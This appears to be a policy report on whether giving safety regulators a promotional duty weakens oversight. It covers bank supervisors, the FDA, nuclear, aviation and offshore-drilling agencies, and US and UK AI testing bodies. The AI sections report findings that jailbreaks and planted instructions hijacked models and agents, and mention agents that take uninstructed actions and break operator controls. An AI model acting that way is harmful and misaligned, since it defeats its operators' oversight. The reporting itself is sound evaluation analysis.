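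Ioannidou found that the Federal Reserve supervised banks less strictly when it raised interest rates, and suggests that it may have been compensating for the pressure higher rates put on banks. It might have feared that bank failures would damage its reputation or spread to other banks. Two economists, Goodhart and Schoenmaker, had suggested that a central bank might instead reinforce its monetary policy by supervising banks more strictly when it raised rates.

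She tested several other explanations:

- The interest rate might have stood in for the business cycle. But growth and unemployment affected all three supervisors in much the same way.
- The Federal Reserve's banks might have been more exposed to changes in interest rates. Her measures of exposure did not follow the same pattern as the main result.
- Trouble at banks might have influenced interest rates. A single bank is unlikely to have that effect, and if banks' health in general had driven the result, it should have appeared at all three agencies.

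The result also held for most other measures of monetary policy, but not for one called the Boschen-Mills index.

The result is open to some doubt because banks could choose their supervisor to some extent, by choosing a state or national charter and by joining the Federal Reserve system or staying out. It also rests largely on one banking crisis, since 86% of the formal actions came between 1990 and 1993. Between 1990 and 1991, while interest rates were falling, the share of banks supervised by the Federal Reserve with a formal action rose from 0.85% to 3.02%. The shares at the other two agencies rose much less in proportion. Anything else that made the Federal Reserve stricter in 1991 would look like an effect of lower interest rates.

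The records for 1990 also have a gap. Agencies did not have to publish written agreements signed before late November of that year, so Ioannidou left out each bank with such an agreement until the agreement ended. If the Federal Reserve relied on these agreements more than the other agencies did, it would look lenient in 1990, when rates were high, even if it was not.

Ioannidou does not conclude that governments should separate the two functions. If bank failures do more damage when credit is expensive, supervising banks more gently at those times could be in the public interest. Gentler supervision is a problem only if the Federal Reserve's priorities differ from society's.

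### Drug approvals before a deadline

A government can also give a safety agency a second goal by setting it a deadline. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. The FDA uses the money to hire more reviewers and, in return, works to target dates for its decisions. This gives the FDA a reason to decide on time, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and looks at the FDA's record when it does. The fee does not reward approval in the way that an issuer-paid rating can, because companies pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

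In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning.

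Withdrawals are rare, so these figures were very uncertain. The withdrawal data were consistent with ratios from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying a few drugs could have changed the result considerably. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and a different group of colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems later.

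Another possible explanation is that difficult cases take longer, so the drugs approved near a deadline were riskier from the start. This is less convincing because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. But reviewers could have delayed some of those decisions to resolve safety doubts, which would make the drugs they eventually approved unusually safe.

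A count of withdrawals also leaves out the benefit to patients who get an effective drug months earlier. In AI evaluation, the developer's release date is often the deadline. Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it concludes would not remove the time pressure, because it could still have to give an answer before finishing its tests.

### The cost of separate agencies

In all these comparisons, a second function or concern was associated with lower scores, milder treatment of firms or more safety problems later. The bank studies offer the most convincing evidence on whether the second function or concern changed decisions, because they compare supervisors who apply the same rules. None of the studies measures the total cost of dividing the work between separate agencies.

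PART scores could not have captured how well programmes worked together, because OMB scored each programme against its own goals. If one agency failed to pass a warning to another, both could still score well. A combined agency might score badly because it had taken on the difficult job of making two programmes work together. Carrigan's gap of 9.5 points is therefore not an estimate of what a government would gain by splitting an agency.

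Research on central banks has measured some of what is lost when the roles are separated. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, argues that a combined structure makes it easier to share information, as the Federal Reserve's defenders did after the financial crisis. Ioannidou describes two attempts to measure how valuable that information is. Peek, Rosengren and Tootell found that confidential ratings of banks' health helped to predict inflation and unemployment. Feldman and colleagues then tested the ratings on data not used to build the forecasts. The ratings did not improve inflation forecasts, and they improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points. Using them would have brought interest rates 0.04 to 0.12 percentage points closer to the best level.

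That benefit is small. A central bank without supervisory duties could also ask another agency for the same ratings. Peek and his co-authors reply that an agency with different goals would collect different information and might rate banks differently. Likewise, if a government separated AI testing from standards writing, the testers might not run the tests the standards writers needed.

Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Goodhart and Schoenmaker found fewer bank failures where the central bank helped to supervise banks. They did not treat this as proof that the combined system was better, since rescuing a bank can cost more than letting it fail. Countries with combined systems also had higher inflation on average and differed in many other ways. A full account of separation would have to weigh duplicated staff, the time firms spend answering two agencies, and the dangers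 each agency leaves to the other against the value of the better decisions.

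## Case histories: agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

Statistical studies compare many agencies at once, whereas historians and official inquiries have examined individual decisions at a few that were responsible for both the growth and the safety of one industry. Governments later reorganised the four agencies below or changed their duties:

| Agency | Goal besides safety | What changed | What came before the change |
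|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Developing nuclear power | Congress divided it in 1974 | Years of criticism, but no major accident at a commercial reactor |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) | Its parent ministry promoted nuclear power | Japan replaced it in 2012 | Meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Promoting air travel | Congress removed the duty in 1996 | The ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people |
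| US Minerals Management Service (MMS) | Leasing the seabed and collecting oil revenue | The Interior Department divided it in 2010 and 2011 | The Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people |

All four agencies had legal powers that most AI evaluators lack, such as refusing a licence or ordering a company to stop. Companies therefore had more to gain from influencing them, and these histories may overstate the pressure on an evaluator that can only give advice.

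### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both helping the new industry grow and licensing its plants. By 1961 the AEC had separated its licensing staff from its development staff, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

The AEC's critics objected most strongly to its decisions on emergency cooling. A reactor that loses its cooling water can melt, so each plant has a backup system to flood the core. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the backup water did not reach the core as it was expected to. The AEC kept licensing plants under interim rules, although some of its own experts testified at public hearings that they doubted those rules.

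The AEC's budget links this decision to its duty to promote nuclear power. The division developing the breeder, a new type of reactor, also controlled funding for safety research, and it gave the breeder priority. In 1973 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research to a separate division. But an agency responsible only for safety might have licensed the same plants, because the model in Idaho was much smaller than a real reactor and the AEC's engineers had reasons to doubt that a full-sized plant would behave the same way.

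In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate agency. Carrigan describes the split as a response to years of allegations that the AEC's regulation was too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from one.

Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, so the change in the law had not immediately changed how they worked.

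The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) presents the 1954 framework, with a single federal regulator, as a model for AI rules that would encourage commercial development, and credits it with helping several generations of Americans innovate safely. But the AEC both promoted and regulated the industry under that law for only 20 years. The safety record since then comes from a divided system, so it is not evidence that one agency can safely do both jobs.

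### The complaint that the NRC became too slow

Critics of the NRC also make the opposite complaint, that a regulator with only a safety goal has little reason to approve anything. A presidential order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cited past reactor permits to make this case. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors it has authorised since then, only two have entered commercial operation.

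Delay can also kill people, for example if a utility burns coal because its reactor is late. But the order's comparison exaggerates the NRC's role. Reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive, and cheap natural gas later made nuclear power less competitive. The NRC, which opened in 1975, also issued some of the 133 permits itself.

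Congress and the president have since made speed and the use of nuclear power part of the NRC's job again:

- In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, so that its licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear technology. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, includes "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear energy.
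- In February 2025 a presidential order put the rules of independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House review.
- The order of May 2025 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy, and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026.

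AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that these orders expose the NRC to political pressure. It says the two departments have a reason to speed up AI adoption, which needs a lot of electricity, and lack relevant experience with radiation limits. The claim about experience is too strong, because the Department of Energy already sets radiation limits for workers at its own laboratories and weapons sites. The paper is more convincing on motives, since a department that wants reactors built quickly has a reason to prefer looser limits.

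The 2024 law is easier to defend than the 2025 deadline. It calls for the NRC to consider the harm from needless restrictions, and even an evaluator with only a safety goal should try to avoid false alarms. A deadline applies whatever reviewers have found so far, and evidence on drug approvals suggests that decisions made just before a deadline may be less safe. Accident records can't yet settle the matter because companies haven't built most of the reactors the new rules will affect.

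### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. NISA was responsible for safety, but the ministry also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between NISA and other parts of the ministry.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant and knocked out power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. NISA had not required TEPCO to protect the plant against this.

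In July 2011 two power companies disclosed that NISA had asked them to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear projects, which is direct evidence that NISA sometimes promoted nuclear power. This does not prove that NISA ignored the tsunami risk in order to promote nuclear power. The parliamentary commission also found that the regulators knew less about the technology than the companies they oversaw, so NISA might have deferred to TEPCO even if it had belonged to another ministry.

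According to Carrigan, the government announced in August 2011 that it would merge NISA with an advisory commission and move the new agency to the Environment Ministry. Parliament gave the agency more independence than the government had planned, and the agency opened in September 2012 as the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

The new authority required plants to meet stricter standards before they could restart. By the end of 2024, only 14 reactors had restarted, compared with the 54 Japan had before the accident. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Regulation became stricter, but any regulator would probably have been stricter after Fukushima, including one inside the industry ministry.

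### The FAA before and after 1996

From 1958 the FAA had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing everyone on board. After an earlier cargo fire in 1988, federal accident investigators had recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers for holds of that kind. The FAA had declined to require them because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits. Three months before the crash, an FAA staff memo had recommended re-examining whether ValuJet was fit to fly, but the airline kept flying.

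Neither decision proves that the promotional duty mattered. An agency with only a safety mandate may also consider costs, and any large agency can mishandle a memo. The government's response to the crash looked more like promotion. The Transportation Secretary, who oversaw the FAA, publicly vouched for ValuJet's safety weeks before the FAA grounded the airline.

In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty to promote air commerce. But the law still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. They wanted to correct a public perception that the FAA's duties conflicted.

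The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's software could push its nose down in response to one faulty sensor, which contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA, and many of them felt pressure from management. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The manufacturer's commercial goals could therefore affect certification even after Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry.

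Boeing's conduct is only part of the explanation, because the FAA itself let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on the software. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the software could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots, but the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA may have expected the warning to reduce the risk enough in the meantime, so its decision doesn't show that it was still trying to help the industry.

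Congress did not split the FAA after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A 2020 law let manufacturers' employees continue to act for the FAA, but required the agency to approve them individually and banned company managers from interfering with their work. AI evaluators also depend on developers' staff for much of their information, and removing an evaluator's promotional duty would not end that dependence.

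### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months.

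Critics accused the MMS of approving drilling too readily. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the agency had accepted a BP spill plan that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and that listed walruses among the mammals of the Gulf of Mexico. A consultant warned in about 2004 that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, but the MMS required no changes. The MMS began discussing safety management standards with the industry in 1991, but they became compulsory only after the spill.

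Investigators had found close personal ties between the agency and the industry. In 2008, the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of energy companies (summarised in AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). A 2010 report described inspectors in Louisiana accepting meals and hunting trips. Many inspectors had also worked on the same platforms and had known the oil workers all their lives.

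One month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up the MMS. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) asked whether the spill would have been less likely if the agency had not collected revenue from the companies it regulated. By deciding to separate revenue collection from regulation, the department implied that it would have been.

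### Carrigan's account of the MMS

Carrigan argues that separating revenue collection from safety addressed a conflict that the MMS had largely avoided. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey collected oil revenue so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. The MMS therefore gave revenue collection its own division, mainly in Colorado, while the engineers and scientists who oversaw drilling worked mainly in Louisiana. The table shows where MMS staff worked in September 2008; those not listed worked elsewhere.

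| Kind of work | Share in Colorado | Share in Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and budgets | 56% | Less than 1% |
| Business | 74% | 4% |
| Engineers and investigators | 5% | 69% |
| Natural and social scientists | 4% | 63% |

The two divisions were so far apart that they had trouble cooperating. When a company corrected its production figures, the offshore division did not tell the revenue division, which needed the corrections to check what the company owed. Inspectors seem unlikely to have gone easy on a platform to raise revenue when their own division neglected such a simple way to help collect it. The 2008 scandal involving drugs and sex took place in the revenue division, so it is weak evidence about how the MMS inspected rigs.

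Carrigan also argues that one of the MMS's funding arrangements gave it no financial reason to favour drilling and, if anything, would have encouraged it to refuse permits. From 1997 Congress let the agency pay for part of its core offshore work, including regulation, with rent from leases that were not yet producing oil. Congress capped the amount in advance, and leaseholders stopped paying this rent once their leases began to produce.

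Carrigan's evidence on budgets is less convincing. Between 1983 and 2002 Congress raised the revenue division's budget by almost 50% after inflation. In the 15 years to 1997 it cut the offshore division's budget by 38%, including a cut of 24% to the programme that regulated safety. Carrigan sees this as a sign that the divisions competed for money rather than working together to maximise revenue. But if Congress funded repairs to revenue collection by cutting safety oversight, combining the two jobs may have harmed safety without changing any inspector's motives. The budget figures can't show which explanation is right.

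Leasing and safety were much closer than revenue and safety. The same division handled both, and often used the same environmental studies for leasing and regulation. This too was a response to earlier problems. Before 1982 two agencies had shared the work, and a congressional committee blamed the division for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan accepts that combining leasing and safety created a possible conflict, but he thinks politics better explains why the MMS favoured drilling:

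- Congress held 21 hearings that involved the MMS's offshore regulation in the agency's first 12 years or so. In its last 15 years it held only one with any extended discussion of the subject.
- A 1995 law reduced companies' payments on deepwater oil. In the five years before it passed, the average depth of water at producing oil wells in the Gulf had increased by less than 4 feet a month. In the next five years it increased by almost 18 feet a month.
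- A 2006 law required the MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of seabed for leasing within a year, of which 5.8 million had previously been off limits.
- From 1996 to 2009 the budgets for leasing and for finding oil both grew by about 3.7% a year, while the budget for regulation grew by 2.3%.

Public opinion had also shifted. In 1991, almost four times as many Americans told Gallup they would put the environment before economic growth as would put growth first. By early 2010, slightly more chose growth. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits.

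Carrigan therefore doubts that a regulator with only a safety goal would have behaved very differently, since the same president and Congress would have controlled its budget and leadership. But the agency's structure could have made political pressure harder to resist. An official responsible for both leasing and safety may struggle to refuse a demand for more leases, while the head of a separate safety agency could at least object without endangering a leasing target. Carrigan allows that separation might give officials some protection from such pressure. The shortage of hearings is also ambiguous, since Congress may have paid less attention to safety because there were fewer spills. Offshore operations spilled about 10,000 barrels from 1992 to 1997, compared with almost 380,000 from 1965 to 1970.

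### Reuniting the offshore agencies

By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. In 2023 it strengthened the separation by moving safety oversight of offshore renewable energy from the leasing agency to the safety agency, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

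In April 2026 the department announced that it would reunite leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Secretary signed the order in July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection will remain separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle*. The department has therefore recombined the two duties Carrigan thought most likely to conflict, while keeping separate the two he thought had interfered least with each other.

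The Interior Department's reasons for merging BSEE and BOEM resemble those for creating the MMS in 1982. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, an association of offshore companies argues that two agencies applying the same law can cause inconsistency and delay. The department promises better coordination with "no regulatory rollbacks". The case for coordination has some basis, since the department's 2010 plan for the split said that the new leasing and safety agencies would need to work closely together.

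Opponents fear that the old problems will return, and senior Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). In August 2026 the Department of the Interior proposed changes, through the merged agency, to its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. In the announcement, carried in Oil & Gas Online as *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, the department promised both "American Energy Dominance" and strong safety oversight.

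No offshore spill as large as Deepwater Horizon's has occurred in US waters since 2010, but this is weak evidence that splitting the MMS worked, because the MMS itself had gone 28 years without a spill of that size.

### Choosing cases by their disasters

Three of these four reorganisations followed a disaster, which makes the cases a poor sample. Carrigan cites research showing that people overestimate how common something is when they can easily recall striking examples. In his statistical study, 38 of the 49 US federal agencies with regulatory duties also had some other function. If second functions had no effect on safety and disasters struck four of the 49 at random, all four would have a second function about 35% of the time. Many of those functions did not involve promoting an industry, so this figure does not apply directly to promotional duties.

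Governments seldom investigate agencies that both promote and regulate an industry unless a disaster occurs, so similar careless decisions at agencies that avoid disasters may go unnoticed. A fair comparison would also have to count disasters, such as the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, that happened under regulators with no duty to promote the industry.

Carrigan notes that politicians sometimes reorganise an agency mainly because they need to be seen to respond. The reforms are therefore not evidence that politicians had found the cause of a disaster. Salazar announced the split into separate leasing and safety agencies in May 2010, before the independent commission reported in January 2011, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* says that the government created them on the commission's recommendation.

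Researchers could learn more by following an agency's routine decisions as its duties change. For the Marine Minerals Administration, they could compare permits, inspections and fines before and after July 2026 without waiting for another blowout. They would still have to separate the effect of the merger from the effect of a president who wants more drilling and might have gotten it even if the two agencies had stayed separate.

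## Government AI evaluation bodies: what their mandates and work show

The US government gave its AI testing institute new duties in June 2025. No disaster preceded the change, and much of the institute's earlier work continued, so researchers can compare what it published before and after. This comparison is hard to make for agencies that governments reorganised after an accident.

### The written duties before and after June 2025

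NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals for the AI Safety Institute's May 2024 strategy: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting the institutions and communities working on safety. The strategy assumed that beneficial AI depends on safety, so safety work would also help the industry. The institute used the language of promotion from early on. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of "promoting safe AI innovation" in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In November 2024 the institute launched a taskforce to test models for national security risks, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists American leadership in AI among the taskforce's aims.

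The U.S. Department of Commerce made the promotional side much more specific when it created CAISI:

| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | National security and public safety risks | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
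| Foreign systems | No separate goal | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and track their adoption |
| Standards | Better test methods, developed with other countries' institutes | Voluntary standards, and US dominance of international ones |
| Regulation abroad | No goal | Guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules |

The last duty conflicts most directly with testing. If CAISI published a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign government could cite it as a reason to regulate that model. CAISI could reply that a rule that addresses a real flaw does not count as unnecessary, but its staff would still know that the finding had made another part of their job harder.

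CAISI's role as industry's main contact is a milder problem, because companies that find testing too slow complain to the testers themselves. CAISI's list of duties also treats countries differently. The agency must assess the capabilities of both American and foreign systems, but its duty to look for hidden malicious behaviour covers only adversaries' systems.

Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list supports him on competitiveness. But CAISI is still responsible for testing for the dangers that most worried its predecessor, so the change added more goals than it removed.

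### What the institute published about American and Chinese models

Under its old name, the institute published flaws it found in specific American models. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and then, with its British counterpart, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The report on Claude found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) worked in most cases. In January 2025 the institute reported that new attacks could hijack an agent built on Claude in 81% of attempts, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

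CAISI handled its later findings on American models differently. On 25 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI had helped both companies find security problems in their systems. The announcement described none of the problems and referred readers to the companies' own blog posts.

Five days later CAISI published a detailed comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* included these results:

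- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them.
- With a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models responded to 8%.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

In the same announcement, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Both remarks could serve as marketing for American AI exporters.

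The difference has innocent explanations. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can test them without a contract. American developers share confidential systems, and a public account of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. The president's AI Action Plan had also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to work with American developers on protecting their systems. Honest staff following both directives would have produced much the same record. The mandate therefore affected what the public learned, even if every published number was right.

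NIST's list of the centre's releases, which runs to mid-2026, includes the two joint tests from 2024 but no similar report on an American model after June 2025. This is harder to attribute to the institute's new duties alone, because the last joint test came out in December 2024, before the government changed and six months before the duties did.

### Whether the promotional duty changed the scores

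Some of CAISI's results favoured Chinese models, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that it adjusted scores to help American firms. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test and was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

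The V4 Pro evaluation is the best documented of these tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI used a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and predicts success from the difference between them.

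V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro had matched models only two months old.

A tester can still influence such a result when it chooses the benchmarks and their weights. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, although they contained different numbers of benchmarks. The leads below are simple averages of CAISI's scores:

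| Subject area | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 33 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points if each area counts equally, and by about 14 if each benchmark does, because the cybersecurity and reasoning tests then count for less. CAISI's statistical model doesn't average percentages in this way, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of weighting can matter.

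Weighting subject areas equally is an ordinary choice, and the wide gaps have a good explanation that doesn't involve favouritism. Two of the three benchmarks with the widest gaps were private. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's scores on private ones will then look worse by comparison. But committing to the benchmarks in advance doesn't rule out all bias, since a tester may already know which kinds of test American models do well on.

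Outsiders could check the scores by repeating the public benchmarks on the same models. To check for bias in what CAISI publishes, they would need a list of every test it completed, with the date, the main finding and whether anyone outside government saw it. If CAISI regularly published serious faults in Chinese models but not equally serious faults in American models that had already been repaired, security concerns could no longer explain the difference.

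OpenAI's gpt-oss would make a particularly good comparison. Its weights are public, like DeepSeek's, so CAISI needs no permission to test it and has no unreleased product to protect. CAISI compared DeepSeek and Kimi with gpt-oss in its reports on those models, but NIST's list contains no separate report on gpt-oss's weaknesses. That could be because the AI Action Plan asked for reports on Chinese models, or because the centre had too few staff. It would be much stronger evidence of bias if CAISI had written a report on gpt-oss and not published it than if it had never written one.

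### Why publication stopped in 2026

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The instruction came from officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. It was to last while the government implemented a new executive order. White House officials also had CAISI take down a notice that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

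This silence had little to do with promoting the industry. OpenAI was on the other side of the argument and publicly asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI's support could mean that CAISI is too soft on the developers it tests, or that OpenAI prefers skilled civilian testers to security officials who might hold up a release without explaining why.

That month the government also imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had given permission to restore access (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). So a department with a promotional aim can still act against an American firm. The episode is weaker evidence of CAISI's own judgement,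 because other officials decide on export controls.

In April 2026 the White House made CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, resign within days, and some officials put this down to the administration's feud with the company. A testing body exposed to such feuds could be harsh on one developer and lenient with its rivals, a risk that a general duty to promote industry would not create.

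Secrecy can also harm the industry it is supposed to serve. The June executive order asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. In August, five Democratic senators complained that outsiders could not see how the government decided to restrict a model, and that customers might turn to Chinese models as a result (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). By then the administration had written a framework for the tests but had not made its contents public. It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

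The centre, now called CAISSI, still publishes some guidance. In October 2026 it published ten practices, written with two security agencies, for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's controls. The practices include using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. General advice of this kind is useful to developers and does not reflect badly on any of them.

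In November two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, though they gave no example of an altered finding. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

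### Voluntary access and political survival

The best defence of an industry-friendly tester is that it depends on developers' cooperation. CAISI cannot legally force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so it needs to offer something in return, such as free security work, technical advice or a friendly contact in government. A stricter body might write a tougher report, but without access to the model.

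A body that serves several goals may also have more supporters when the government changes. The American institute outlasted the administration that created it, and its national security taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. MacKenzie quoted the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation crediting support from both parties and from industry groups. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding.

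But OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024, before CAISI had any duty to guard them against foreign rules, so that promotional duty was not needed to get them to sign. Developers had another reason to cooperate in 2024, because an executive order then in force required them to report safety test results for the most powerful models. The later plan to work with three more companies is better evidence for the defence, although CAISI had to take down the announcement.

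The centre has survived, but by November 2026 it had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its assessments of models. The change of mandate may have kept the new government from closing it, and a weakened tester may be better than none. This defence of the change is plausible but unproven, because nobody can know what the government would have done otherwise.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

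UK AISI has no formal duty to promote the industry, but its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does. In January 2025 the British government adopted a plan to speed up the use of AI and attract investment in it. In February it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. It made a similar agreement with OpenAI in July, and the institute was testing both companies' models.

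The institute has published unwelcome findings both before and after the change. In May 2024 it reported that five unnamed leading models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Later that year it was jointly responsible for the critical report on Claude. In December 2025 it reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The department's interest in growth evidently didn't stop the institute from publishing general criticism of the industry.

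However, general criticism is less risky for the institute than naming a product. A reader who learns that every system has a weakness can't tell which one to avoid, so no developer loses customers to its rivals. The institute, like CAISI, depends on developers granting access voluntarily, which would be reason enough to avoid naming products even without pressure from ministers.

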